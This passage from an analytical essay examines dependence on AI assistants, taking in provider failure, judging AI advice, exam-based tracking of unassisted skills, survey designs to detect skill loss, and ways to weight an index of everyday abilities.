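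### When the company fails

Character.AI, which lets people chat with AI companions, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that the service would keep running and that users' data would move to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

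Unlike an outage, the bankruptcy gave adult users about seven weeks between the announcement and the auction. That was enough for the tenant's son to complete his 42 days of learning to write a letter, if he started at once. The more urgent problem was what would happen to users' conversations. According to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, officials from most American states objected to including them in the sale. Neither moving to a rival nor learning to manage without AI by itself removes the data the old company holds.

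Users under 18 will lose their accounts because of the sale. A rival provider can offer them another companion, but it won't have their earlier conversations. Writing skill can't replace a companion either, though friends might. A letter-writing service would be easier to replace if the tenant had saved her correspondence.

### Judging the new provider's work

Suppose the tenant suspects that her AI system got worse after an update. She can switch to another within minutes, but she then has to judge whether its letters are any better. People often fail to notice mistakes in fluent answers. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a study by Kabir and colleagues, who found that 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect and that users overlooked the errors 39 per cent of the time. Current systems make far fewer mistakes of this kind, but the remaining ones may be harder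 to spot.

Other users' ratings are of limited help in comparing providers. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, average satisfaction was almost the same for Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, between 3.78 and 3.80 out of 5. People who started with ChatGPT gave it an average of 4.16, while those who came to it from another system gave it 2.82. Both groups rated the same product, so the scores probably reflect habit and expectations, or what led people to try it, as well as quality.

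A person who switches AI providers could compare the new system's advice with the old one's, as some participants in *One Is Not Enough* do with different systems when accuracy matters. This works less well if the systems make the same mistakes, which they may do because companies train them on much of the same text. Suppose each system gives bad advice in 10 per cent of cases, and both give the same bad advice in 5 per cent. When the old system is wrong, the new one will repeat the mistake half the time, and their agreement will falsely reassure her.

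The two systems will disagree in nearly 10 per cent of cases. She then knows that one is wrong, but half the time it is the new one. To choose between them, she needs to know something about housing disputes or ask someone who does. A housing adviser might settle the question in ten minutes, far less time than it would take to write the letter.

### What her own skill cannot supply

A person who can judge and write letters still loses a lot when she gives up AI. If she volunteers for a tenants' association and handles 30 complaints a week, she can't spend two evenings on each letter. If her dispute depends on how tribunals have treated similar leaks, she can write a well-organised letter and still not know what they decided. A rival AI system could help with both problems, and a solicitor could help with the second.

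Her skill is also limited to what she has already learned. Bonabi and colleagues report that developers took up 8 per cent fewer new programming languages during the Italian ban, although this result was only weakly significant. An experienced developer may manage familiar work without AI and still be slower to learn something new.

### Substitutes and complements

Two alternatives are substitutes if having one makes the other less useful, and complements if it makes the other more useful. As protection against outages, the tenant's ability to write and her access to a second provider are substitutes. With one provider that is down 1 per cent of the time, she needs to write for herself that often. A second provider that fails independently reduces this to 0.01 per cent, while one that shares half its downtime with the first reduces it only to 0.5 per cent. Her own skill therefore remains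 more useful when the providers share more causes of failure.

Another provider can also replace a person's own skill when a single company raises its price, closes or is banned, because she can get the letter written with either. She usually has some time to switch, so access to a rival is probably enough for most people. If a ban or price rise affects every AI company, she is left with her own skill, human help or, if the law still allows it, a local model.

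When a system's behaviour changes or its advice seems doubtful, the useful skill is judgement, and it complements access. Suppose each provider has a 60 per cent chance of giving good advice on a difficult question, independently of the others. A tenant who can't recognise good advice gets it 60 per cent of the time, however many providers she consults. A tenant who can recognise it needs only one of them to be right:

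| Providers consulted | Good advice without judgement | Good advice with judgement |
|---|---|---|
| One | 60% | 60% |
| Two | 60% | 84% |
| Three | 60% | 94% |

Each additional provider makes a person's judgement more valuable because she has to choose between them, though the increase is smaller if the providers make the same errors. The same applies to human advisers.

If a person distrusts AI in general, having more AI providers to choose from won't help her. Her alternatives are then to write for herself or hire a human professional, and either can substitute for the other.

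Most people could therefore let their writing lapse at fairly low risk if they kept practising their judgement. But it may be hard to maintain judgement without writing. Participants in Oh and colleagues' study said they understood their work better when they had to construct the reasoning themselves, and people may learn to recognise a good complaint partly by writing some.

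## Examinations without AI as a record of a population's ability

To find out whether a country's people are losing their ability to write or to judge advice, someone has to test a sample of them without AI, in the same way, year after year. Governments already pay for several large supervised tests that people take without a chatbot, and some of these tests began decades before AI systems could write. If they measured the right things, a country could track unassisted ability at almost no extra cost.

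The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, tests 15-year-olds through the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) and adults through the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC). The United States has the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has a main test and a separate long-term trend test. Most countries also hold school-leaving examinations and license people to enter professions such as medicine and law.

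| Test | Who takes it | What it covers | How often | Latest round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISA | 15-year-olds at school in 91 countries and economies | Reading, mathematics, science | Every three or four years | 2025 |
| PIAAC | People aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries | Literacy, numeracy, problem solving | About every ten years | 2022–23 |
| Main NAEP | American fourth and eighth graders, sometimes twelfth | Mainly reading and mathematics | Every two years | 2026, results due in 2027 |
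| NAEP long-term trend | Americans aged 9 and 13 | Reading, mathematics | Every few years | 2024–25 |
| School-leaving examinations | Pupils finishing school | The subjects they study | Every year | Varies |
| Licensing examinations | People entering a profession | That profession's knowledge | Usually once per person | Varies |

The first four use samples. In *International launch of PISA 2025* (Cormann, 2026), the OECD's Secretary-General compares PISA, in which 760,000 students represented about 33 million, to an opinion poll.

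A paper test keeps AI out almost automatically, and NAEP's long-term trend test is still on paper. When a test is taken on a computer, the organisers have to make sure it doesn't offer an assistant. This was simple when NAEP staff brought their own devices, but *What's on the Horizon for the 2026 Nation's Report Card* (Soldner and Muldoon, 2026) explains that most schools could use their own in 2026. A school laptop may come with a built-in writing assistant. Any programme whose scores are meant to count as unassisted should publish which aids it blocked in each round.

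School-leaving examinations usually forbid phones and notes in the exam hall, which rules out chatbots too. Pupils can use chatbots for coursework they write at home, so a researcher would have to leave those marks out.

### How scores stay comparable

PISA tests different students in each round and changes some of the questions. The organisers repeat the rest so that they can put the rounds on one scale. If students answer 60 per cent of the repeated questions correctly in one round and 55 per cent in the next, the organisers can treat the drop as a fall in ability. They can then place the new questions on the old scale by comparing them with the repeated ones.

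A different set of repeated questions would have given a slightly different result. Statisticians call this uncertainty linking error, and testing more students would not have reduced it. Robitzsch and Lüdtke explain in *An Examination of the Linking Error Currently Used in PISA* that it adds to the sampling error from testing only some students. In reading, the linking error between PISA 2000 and PISA 2018 was about 4 points, according to the OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019).

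NAEP's long-term trend test probably has the most stable scale, because it has repeated many of the same questions since the 1970s, as Carrillo (2026) reports in *After years of declines, young students show gains in reading and math*. The main NAEP test adopted new frameworks for reading and mathematics, school-owned devices and automated scoring of reading in 2026. These changes complicate comparisons with scores from before chatbots, just when researchers most want those comparisons. The organisers are running a study to separate the effects of the new devices and frameworks from real changes in what students know.

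School-leaving examinations are even harder to compare from year to year. Examiners usually write new questions each year and may move the grade boundaries to allow for difficulty, so ability could fall while the pass rate stays steady. The advantage of these examinations is that nearly everyone tries hard. Licensing examinations are also poor at showing loss of ability, because most doctors and lawyers never sit them again after passing. Pilots are an exception because they face regular checks.

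### What the latest scores show

Average scores in reading and mathematics in PISA 2025 were the lowest since the programme began (OECD, 2026). The table compares the changes across OECD countries before and after 2022. The first column is the difference between the other two, which give the ten-year changes and the changes the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports for the last three years. Students of about 15 typically gain around 20 points in a year of schooling.

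| Change in average score | 2015 to 2022 | 2022 to 2025 | Whole decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | −14 | −14 | −28 |
| Mathematics | −13 | −9 | −22 |
| Science | −7 | 0 | −7 |

Education International's *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance* (2026), from the global federation of teachers' unions, lists excessive use of AI among the causes of the decline. By 2025, 46 per cent of students in OECD countries used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*.

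But chatbots reached the public only in late 2022, after that year's PISA round, so they can't explain the falls in the first column. By that round, half the decade's fall in reading and more than half the fall in mathematics had already happened.

The best evidence for an AI effect in these figures is that reading scores then fell faster, losing 14 points in seven years and another 14 in the next three, while science scores stopped falling. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if students mainly used chatbots to avoid reading and writing. But they also use chatbots for science homework, and several other things changed over the same three years.

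The OECD offers an explanation for the fall in reading without mentioning AI. It points to students' attention and effort, classroom disruption, schools' difficulty in meeting more varied needs, and wider changes such as absence and reading habits. Students' performance fell most on questions with long texts. The share who answered simple reading items quickly and wrongly rose from almost 7 per cent in 2018 to 11 per cent in 2025 (9 per cent in the volume's summary). Students also reported trying less hard on the test, which carries no reward for them.

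Lower effort could be mistaken for lower ability in exam records, because a student who doesn't try looks the same as one who can't do the work. The OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* reports checks for lower effort. If students had become less able to concentrate for two hours, reading scores should have fallen most among those who took the reading test second. More often, they fell most among those who took it first. The share of students who gave the same answer to contradictory statements in the questionnaire fell slightly. These checks make growing tiredness an unlikely explanation, but they wouldn't detect students who tried a little less from the first question.

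The pandemic's effect is also hard to separate out. Students who took PISA in 2025 were 10 or 11 when it began. Sweden didn't close its schools in the first months and its reading score fell by 21 points, whereas Costa Rica closed its schools for about 20 weeks and its score didn't change significantly. So the length of closures doesn't predict the fall in scores, although long-term absence might have contributed. Among fourth graders in OECD countries, the share who missed school at least once every two weeks rose from 10.7 per cent in 2019 to 14.8 per cent in 2023.

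The sample of students can also change. When more teenagers stay in school, PISA covers some who would previously have left, so the average may fall even if no individual has become less able. The OECD found that changes in the student body don't explain the overall decline, but individual countries' samples can still have problems. Chalkbeat's *U.S. moves up in PISA test score rankings* (2026) reports that the OECD couldn't rule out bias in the American results because too few schools responded.

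A pandemic effect in NAEP scores could easily be mistaken for an AI effect. *Reading and Mathematics Scores Improve for 9-Year-Old Students* (NCES, 2026) reports that nine-year-olds improved in both subjects between 2022 and 2025, while 13-year-olds showed no change from 2023. The difference looks like harm from AI because older children presumably use chatbots more. But the 13-year-olds lost part of primary school when schools closed, while children who were nine in early 2025 were four or five at the time and had mostly not started school.

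### Comparisons that could isolate an AI effect

In PISA 2025, students reported how often they used chatbots for schoolwork. Those who never used AI to draft written work scored higher in science than those who did. Students who used AI weekly "to help me learn" did about as well as those who never used it for that purpose, after the OECD adjusted for family background.

The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* warns that these differences don't show that AI lowered anyone's score. The results for summarising texts and researching new topics strongly support this warning. Students who used AI for these tasks twice a year or less did worse than those who used it between once a month and twice a week. Such rare use can hardly have lowered their science scores, so the groups must differ in other ways. Weaker students may also turn to AI because they find the work hard.

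Comparing countries doesn't help much either. Students in Japan and Estonia use AI less for schoolwork than students in Korea and Singapore. Over the past decade, reading scores fell by 7 points in Japan, 21 in Estonia, 14 in Korea and 3 in Singapore. These scores show no sign that the countries with heavier use fell further, but four countries are too few to establish anything, and much of that decade came before chatbots.

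A better comparison would test the same people on skills that AI has taken over and skills it has barely touched. Suppose adults' scores for writing letters fall by 4 points over three years, while their scores for planning a room's furniture with a tape measure fall by 3. Lower effort or a change in the sample would probably affect both scores, which leaves about 1 point that AI might explain. This works only if the two scores were changing at the same rate before AI arrived. Reading and science scores in PISA don't meet this condition, because reading had been falling about twice as fast.

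The strongest comparison would use random assignment. If a ministry plans to give every school an AI system over two years, it could draw lots to decide which schools get it first, then compare the two groups' results in examinations pupils already take. Curriculum changes, the pandemic and the difficulty of the paper would affect both groups alike. Examination results would be much more useful for this comparison than as a national trend, although many pupils in the second group would already have AI at home.

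### Adults and everyday tasks

PISA and NAEP test a new group of young people each time. They could therefore detect never-skilling, if a later group had less skill than an earlier one did at the same age, but they can't show whether anyone has lost a skill they once had.

PIAAC tests adults, but only a small share of them. Schleicher, who directs education and skills at the OECD, says its latest round sampled 160,000 adults to represent 673 million, or about one in 4,200. Rounds are roughly a decade apart, so the tenant will probably never take it. If AI changed her abilities between 2023 and 2026, the survey would record the change in the 2030s, mixed with the effects of everything else that had happened by then.

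The 2022–23 round is a useful baseline because the first chatbots had only just appeared. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* reports that almost one in three adults scored at or below Level 1 in literacy or numeracy. This share had grown significantly in 11 of the 27 countries that took part in both rounds, so further growth there in the next round would continue a trend that began before chatbots. The results also mean that many adults probably couldn't have written an adequate complaint before AI, so they had no exit option of their own to lose.

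To measure loss directly, a survey has to test the same people again. Germany did this once, 3.5 years after the first PIAAC round. Comparisons between people of different ages had suggested that skills decline from about age 30. *Age and Cognitive Skills* (Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues, 2025) followed individuals instead and found that average skills rose into people's forties, then fell slightly in literacy and more in numeracy. Older people in the earlier comparisons had apparently scored lower because they grew up with different schooling.

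Hanushek and colleagues also found that skills fell at older ages only among people who used them less than average. This fits the idea that delegating a task to AI could weaken a person's skill at it. But the researchers did not assign people to use their skills more or less, and some people may read and calculate less because their abilities are already declining.

These examinations are also limited by the subjects they cover. PIAAC tests whether an adult can understand a written text, which the tenant must do to read her agreement, but not whether she can write a letter or decide whether a settlement is fair. Someone could keep the same literacy score for twenty years while losing the ability to do either. The tests are best for measuring the basic skills that everyday tasks require, and a country would need new tests to measure how well people do the tasks themselves.

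### Adding a paired test to a national survey

Anderson and Zaza (2026) propose a test design that a new survey could use. As Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe it, the design gives each person one task with AI and a matched task without it, in order to detect "fluent dependence". This is when work done with AI meets the marking criteria although the person hasn't developed the ability it seems to show.

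In PISA 2025, students took a test of solving problems with computational tools as well as tests in the core subjects. Almost two-thirds reached the relevant level, but only half did so while also showing basic proficiency in science, reading and mathematics. The difference isn't a dependence gap, because the tests set different tasks.

A national survey could use two invented disputes of equal difficulty, one about a leak and one about a broken boiler. Each respondent would write one letter with AI and one without. If everyone wrote the unaided letter second, tiredness would lower the scores. The AI could also have an effect of its own, because Liu's participants did worse alone just minutes after using a chatbot. The survey should therefore assign people at random to four groups:

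| Group | First letter | Second letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leak, without AI | Boiler, with AI |
| 2 | Boiler, without AI | Leak, with AI |
| 3 | Leak, with AI | Boiler, without AI |
| 4 | Boiler, with AI | Leak, without AI |

Suppose unaided letters average 58 in groups 1 and 2 but 54 in groups 3 and 4. Tiredness or recent AI use could explain the 4-point gap. A fifth group that wrote both letters without AI would show how much of the gap was due to tiredness. The safest figure for the national record is 58, because groups 1 and 2 had not just used AI.

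The organisers would also have to decide which AI system people use. If they chose the latest one each time, assisted scores would rise as AI improved. They could keep an open-weight model unchanged for years, which would give a steadier comparison and a check on the unaided scores. If people have only lost skill, the model should make up for most of the loss, and the letters they write with it should be about as good as before. If both scores fall in the same year, it is more likely that people tried less hard, that the sample changed or that the markers became stricter. The check isn't conclusive, because a widespread loss of judgement could also lower both scores.

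Supervision would be the main expense. Contractor and Reyes had students put their phones away and work behind privacy dividers, with staff in the room, and some still broke the rules. A survey could send an interviewer to people's homes with a tablet that runs only the test. It could also pay people partly according to their results, as Contractor and Reyes did, and this might reduce the problem of low effort that affects PISA. Respondents who need a screen reader or another assistive device would keep it for both letters, and the survey would record this.

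### How small a change a survey could detect

Suppose letter scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale. The smallest change that a survey would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting is about

$$2.8\,\sqrt{\frac{2(1-r)\,D\,\sigma^2}{n} + L^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of people tested each time, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, $D$ allows for people in the same area being alike, and $L$ is the linking error. The correlation $r$ is zero if the survey tests new people each time. If it tests the same people again, $r$ might be about 0.7, because good writers mostly stay good. With $D$ at 1.5 and no linking error, the results in points are:

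| People tested each time | New people | Same people again |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| 2,000 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 5,000 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Suppose a quarter of adults have AI write all their letters, and each loses 8 points on a test of unaided letter writing. The national average would then fall by 2 points. A survey of 1,000 people would probably detect this if it retested the same people, but one that recruited 2,000 new people each time might easily miss it. These sample sizes count only people who write the unaided letter first, so a survey that randomizes the order would need twice as many people in total.

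Linking error, which comes from comparing scores on different sets of disputes, could cancel much of the precision gained from a larger sample. If using new disputes each year adds an error of 1 point, the smallest change that a survey of 5,000 new people can detect rises from 1.4 points to 3.1, which is no better than a survey of 1,000 without that error. Keeping some disputes secret and repeating them would be a better use of money than enlarging the sample.

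People may do better on a retest because they know what to expect, and those who found the test unpleasant may refuse to return. The usual remedy is to replace part of the sample each year. The organisers can then compare returning members with new ones to see how much practice has raised scores, and can still track individual losses among those who return. Even a very precise survey would measure only the change in ability, and the organisers would still need one of the comparisons above to attribute it to AI.

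### Questionnaires and usage logs

People are poor judges of whether they could manage without AI, just as pilots misjudged their own skills after time away from flying, so asking them is less reliable than an examination, though much cheaper. In an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, cited by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, AI improved people's logical reasoning, but they were still poor judges of how well they had done. Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI had changed their test scores, or would have changed them. Students who had used AI gave estimates close to the measured effect, while those who had not used it overestimated the effect.

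Self-reports are more useful for measuring how often people use AI, but researchers should still check them against other records. Contractor and Reyes combined self-reports with observation and chat logs, and found that only about 68 per cent of the students who were allowed to use AI did so. Counting everyone with access as a user would therefore have misclassified nearly a third of them.

Companies' logs don't depend on users' memories, and they cover far more people than any survey. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues used an automated system to rate Claude conversations for signs that the user might be losing control of her beliefs, values or actions. The system also rated conditions that make this more likely, such as how much the user relied on the AI, on a four-level scale with "severe" at the top.

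This scale measures reliance as it appears in one conversation. Suppose the tenant and her son each type "just write it for me, I need to send it today". A rater would give them the same level, although she scores 60 without AI and he scores 20. If the son then gave up sending letters, his reliance would disappear from the logs, but his ability would be as low as before.

One of the study's summaries describes people who asked the AI for complete romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and accepted them almost word for word, "without developing independent communication capacity". The transcripts show that these people relied heavily on the AI, but not whether their ability developed, because they contain no messages the people wrote alone, before or after. Some may have been able to write their own messages but lacked confidence, while others may have learned from the examples,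 as Lira's participants did with cover letters.

Trends in logs also depend on whose conversations they contain. Among conversations with user feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues say this could reflect a change in who leaves feedback. Logs from one company also omit people who switch to a rival or stop using AI.

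Logs would be more informative if some people in a paired survey agreed to share theirs. Researchers could then see whether those who rely most on AI later write worse letters by themselves. If the relationship were strong and stayed the same between rounds, researchers could use logs to roughly estimate unassisted ability in the years between tests. They would need to check the relationship regularly, because a new AI system might change how people ask for help without changing what they can do alone.

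## Choosing and weighting tasks for an index of unassisted ability

People use AI to write letters, compare loans, plan journeys and check what they read about their health, so a national survey that measured only unaided letter-writing, however precisely, could reveal little about how well they would manage without AI. An index would combine scores on several tasks. Its designers must choose the tasks, what score is good enough and how much weight each task gets. Any of these choices can change how people rank.

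The builder also has to decide whose ability to count. OPHI's *Technical introduction to the AF Method*, a guide from an Oxford research centre on poverty, makes this the first step, and the usual choice is a person or a household. If the index counted households, the tenant's son would count as able to write a complaint for as long as he lived with his mother. That would describe his fallbacks correctly but hide that he never learned to write one himself. An index of unassisted ability should therefore test individuals and record separately who they live with.

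### Which tasks to include

The simplest rule is to pick the tasks that come up most often. Another is to pick those that do the most harm when nobody does them properly. The two rules can give opposite answers, as they do with these invented figures:

| Task | How often it needs doing | Typical loss if done badly | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday email | 300 times a year | £0.10 | £30 |
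| Route to a new place | 50 times a year | £2 | £100 |
| Formal letter | Once in two years | £800 | £400 |
| Loan calculation | Once in five years | £3,000 | £600 |

Ranking the tasks by frequency puts emails first and loans last, and ranking them by yearly loss gives the exact reverse order. Frequency is easier to measure, but a survey has to measure how often a task needs doing, not how often people do it themselves. Otherwise every task that people hand to AI would gradually drop off the list.

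Harm is the better guide to exit options, because they depend on avoiding serious loss, but it is harder to estimate. Losing £800 matters more to some tenants than to others, and it is hard to put a price on the harm to someone who stops taking a medicine because of a false story online.

Researchers could also choose tasks that people need in order to judge advice, since another provider can't replace that ability. This rule would favour judging loans and health claims over judging routes, because a driver soon finds out that a route was wrong. Researchers would also ask people to spot badly drafted letters instead of writing their own. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* would probably lead to a similar list, since its approach protects the capacity to make informed decisions.

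All these rules leave the choice to researchers, and writers on capability have argued for years about whether that is acceptable. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed ten central capabilities for everyone because she thought people might protect trivial or even harmful freedoms without a definite list. Sen was willing to list capabilities for a particular purpose but rejected a permanent list drawn up by theorists. He wanted the people a policy affects to decide which capabilities count, as Robeyns (2017) explains in *Critiques and Debates*.

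*Sen's Capability Approach and Gender Inequality* (Robeyns, 2003) proposed standardising how researchers choose a list, instead of the list itself. *Choosing Dimensions* (Alkire, 2008) sets out four of the procedure's requirements. Researchers should publish and defend their list. They should explain how they arrived at it, for example through public meetings or studies of people's values. They should draw up an ideal list before considering what is feasible to measure, and then a practical one. The ideal list should leave out nothing important. For unassisted ability, it might include deciding whether to accept a settlement or how to care for an ageing parent. A survey with an hour for each person would probably have to drop both, but readers could see what was missing.

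Alkire thinks continuing public deliberation is the ideal way to choose when it works well, but she warns that powerful people can dominate it and that nobody can compare results over time if the list keeps changing. An index meant to show a trend therefore needs a compromise. Researchers could draw up a shortlist based on harm and the need for judgement, a panel of ordinary people could revise it, and the organisers could then keep it fixed for ten years. The designers of the UN's Human Development Index set a precedent for being open about such choices. They chose income, education and length of life partly because most countries had the data, but they published their reasons, so critics could and did dispute them.

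A short list might contain four tasks. It would include writing formal letters and doing loan calculations because mistakes are expensive, and finding routes because people travel so often. It would also include judging health claims, such as whether a supplement prevents strokes, because people need some way to tell good advice from bad.

### A scale that doctors already use

In 1969 M. Powell Lawton and Elaine Brody published a scale for assessing whether older people can live independently. It covers eight activities: using the telephone, shopping, preparing meals, housekeeping, laundry, transport, taking medicines and managing money. Each scores 1 or 0, so the total runs from 0 to 8. According to HIGN's *The Lawton Instrumental Activities of Daily Living (IADL) Scale*, a guide for nurses, the scale takes 10 to 15 minutes to administer and is widely used. People need these activities to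 live at home, so selecting them is close to choosing tasks by how much harm a person would suffer if unable to do them.

The scoring is too coarse for an index of unassisted ability. In the Merck Manuals version, someone who buys small daily items but needs help with banking and major purchases gets the full point for managing money, the same as someone who can compare two mortgages. HIGN adds that the scale may miss small changes and that it relies on reports from patients or relatives rather than on watching anyone do the task. The original check on whether two raters agreed involved only twelve people.

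Clinicians originally left cooking, housekeeping and laundry out of the scale for men, who could therefore score at most 5. HIGN says clinicians should now assess everyone on all eight tasks, but then a man who has never done the laundry loses a point without having declined. *Gendered Expectations Distort Male-Female Differences in Instrumental Activities of Daily Living* (2019) notes that many such questions concern household work that women have mostly done, especially among people who are now old.

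Dufournet, Moutet and colleagues (2021), in *Proposition of a corrected measure of the Lawton instrumental activities of daily living score*, found how common this is among 2,391 patients at French memory clinics. Sixty-nine per cent of the men had never done at least one of the activities, compared with 17 per cent of the women. For laundry alone, the figures were 61 per cent and less than 1 per cent. The researchers proposed a corrected score,

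$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score}}{8-a} \times 8,$$

where $a$ is the number of activities the person has never done. A man who has never cooked, cleaned or done laundry but manages the other five now scores 8 instead of 5. The correction reduced the average difference between women and men from 1.23 points to 0.56.

This correction makes sense for a doctor who wants to know whether a patient has declined, but in an index of unassisted ability it would hide never-skilling. If the tenant's son could do three of the four tasks but had never written a formal letter, he would still get full marks. An index should instead score any task a person can't do as failed, and record separately whether they ever learned it.

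### Two cutoffs

*Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (Alkire and Foster, 2009) proposes a way of counting the poor that can be adapted to count people who lack several abilities. It sets a threshold for each task and a minimum number of tasks on which a person must fall short before the index counts her. With four tasks, a minimum of one would include many people who manage perfectly well, while a minimum of four would miss someone who can find her way but can't do the other three tasks.

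Alkire and Foster's main measure for data of this kind, the adjusted headcount, is

$$M_0 = H \times A,$$

where $H$ is the share of people whom the index counts and $A$ is the average share of tasks on which those people fall short. Suppose that out of 100 adults, 50 fall short on no task, 20 on one, 15 on two, 10 on three and 5 on all four.

| Tasks needed to count | People counted ($H$) | Adjusted headcount ($M_0$) |
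|---|---|---|
| At least one | 50% | 0.25 |
| At least two | 30% | 0.20 |
| At least three | 15% | 0.125 |
| All four | 5% | 0.05 |

With the cutoff at two, the 30 people counted fall short 80 times out of a possible 120, so $A$ is two-thirds and $M_0$ is 0.20. If ten of them who fell short on two tasks later fall short on a third, $H$ stays at 30 per cent but $M_0$ rises to 0.225. Researchers can also split $M_0$ by task to see which tasks contribute most.

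The best thresholds are based on practical results outside the test. For a letter, the threshold could be the score it needs to get a proper answer. For a loan, it could be choosing the cheaper of two offers, and for a route, arriving no more than fifteen minutes later than with GPS. Alkire and Foster accept that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary and recommend repeating the calculation with nearby values. They suggest doing the same with the cutoff for the number of tasks. In their example, which used data on 45,884 American adults, the three main ethnic groups ranked in the same order at every cutoff from one to four. If a ranking of regions changed with the cutoff, the organisers would have to report that.

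### One strong profile and one even one

Suppose two people are tested on all four tasks unaided, with each task scored from 0 to 1. The geometric mean in the table is the fourth root of each person's four scores multiplied together.

| | Letter | Loan | Route | Health claim | Average | Geometric mean | Tasks below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 1 |
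| Person B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |

A has the higher average, but B has the higher geometric mean and fewer tasks below the threshold. The rankings differ because each rule reflects a different view of choice.

The average measures how much choice a person has by the total amount she can do, so A's excellent letters make up for her getting lost. This is reasonable if she can trade, for instance by writing a neighbour's letters in return for lifts, but less reasonable when she has to find a hospital by herself at night.

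The geometric mean suits the view that a person needs some ability at everything and that a strength only partly makes up for a weakness. Raising A's route score from 0.1 to 0.2 would add about 0.10 to her geometric mean, while raising her letter score from 0.9 to 1.0 would add only 0.01. But a zero on any task makes the whole index zero. A blind lawyer who had to take one of the tests without her screen reader would appear to have no ability, which strengthens the disability objection.

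Counting the tasks a person can do well enough without AI is closest to the idea of an exit option. If a score of 0.5 is good enough, a higher score adds nothing, and a high score on one task can't make up for a low score on another. At this threshold, A can do without AI on three tasks and B on all four. But the count depends heavily on the threshold. Raising it to 0.7 leaves A's count at three and reduces B's to zero.

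The average also assumes that a difference of 0.1 means the same on every task and at every level, but marks for letters have no natural unit. If the researchers replaced every score with its square root, nobody's rank on any task would change, but A's average would become 0.79 and B's 0.81, so B would lead. Counting avoids this problem because rescaling moves the scores and the threshold together. This is partly why Alkire and Foster favour their adjusted headcount for such data.

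Counting is also easier to explain. *Normative Choices in Measurement Design*, a chapter on poverty measures, reports that Mexico's committee on measuring poverty wanted a method that was understandable and easy to describe. Most people would understand a report that three in ten adults can't do at least two of four everyday tasks without AI, but few would understand a national geometric mean of 0.52.

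### Who sets the weights

These comparisons give each task equal weight, which suits a list whose items matter about equally. If some tasks matter more, experts such as debt advisers could set the weights, or a survey could ask people how much they would mind losing each ability. Researchers could also weight tasks by what people lose when a task goes wrong. The table uses invented weights to show how A's overall score would change. A scores 0.9 on every task except the route, so the overall score depends only on the route's share of the total weight. B scores 0.65 in every row.

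| Source of weights | Weight on the route | A's average | A's geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25% | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Experts | 10% | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Survey | 40% | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Stakes | 5% | 0.86 | 0.81 |

A has the higher average if the route gets less than about 31 per cent of the weight, and the higher geometric mean if it gets less than about 15 per cent.

None of these sources is clearly best. Debt advisers know what a bad loan does to people, but they mostly meet people whose loans went wrong and may overrate their own subject. Survey answers come closest to what people value, but people notice when they get lost and may never find out that they overpaid for a loan, so they could give route-finding too much weight. Weights based on money lost would favour the problems of people who borrow large sums, unless the researchers measured each loss against income. And if the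 researchers had already used the same estimates of harm to choose the tasks, any errors would count twice.

A counting method can also use weights. Alkire and Foster describe a scheme that gives one item half the total weight and divides the rest equally among the others. If judging health claims had half the weight and the cutoff were also half, the index would count anyone who couldn't judge the claims and anyone who fell short on all three other tasks. A panel that thought judging health claims essential might prefer this to equal weights.

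Alkire and Foster quote Foster and Sen's earlier argument that weights can be set without a referendum but should stay open to criticism and have reasonable public acceptance. The organisers could publish results with equal weights and state how far the weights would have to move to change the main conclusion, as with the 31 per cent for A and B. They could also release the scores for each task so anyone who disagreed could apply other weights.

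### Skill, relearning and access side by side

Besides unassisted scores, an index could report how many people could regain or learn a skill in a short time, and how many have another tool or person to turn to. Invented figures for one country might look like this:

| Task | Can do it now | Could do it after ten hours' practice | Have a usable alternative | Have none of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
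| Formal letter | 40% | 65% | 80% | 12% |
| Loan calculation | 35% | 60% | 85% | 9% |
| Route | 75% | 90% | 90% | 3% |
| Health claim | 30% | 40% | 60% | 30% |

The second column of figures includes people who can already do the task. Practice would help many people with letters but few with health claims, so a government worried about health claims might do better to improve public advice or schooling than to offer refresher courses.

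The survey has to collect all the information from the same people to fill in the last column. For letters, 35 per cent would still fall short after ten hours' practice and 20 per cent have no usable alternative. From those two figures alone, the share in both groups could be anything from zero to 20 per cent.

A single combined score would lose most of this information. Suppose a country averages its scores for skill and access. If skill falls from 0.60 to 0.45 over five years while access rises from 0.50 to 0.65, the combined score stays at 0.55 and hides the loss of skill. Choosing a weight for access would also mean taking a side in the dispute between the three views of unassisted ability without arguing for it.

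No single formula for combining scores suits every reason for leaving. Suppose a person scores 0.2 for skill and 0.9 for access. In an outage, either skill or access is enough, so her position is close to 0.9. If her AI system gives bad advice, she needs the skill to notice it before her access is any use, so her position is closer to 0.2. The average, 0.55, is too low for the first case and too high for the second.

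There is still a case for an overall figure. *Normative Choices in Measurement Design* cites Wolff and de-Shalit's argument that governments need one to divide up their budgets, and that disadvantages cluster in the same people. The share of people who have none of the three fallbacks could serve as this figure. Counting people who lack all three for at least two tasks would show where the problems cluster without letting a rise in access cancel out a loss of skill.

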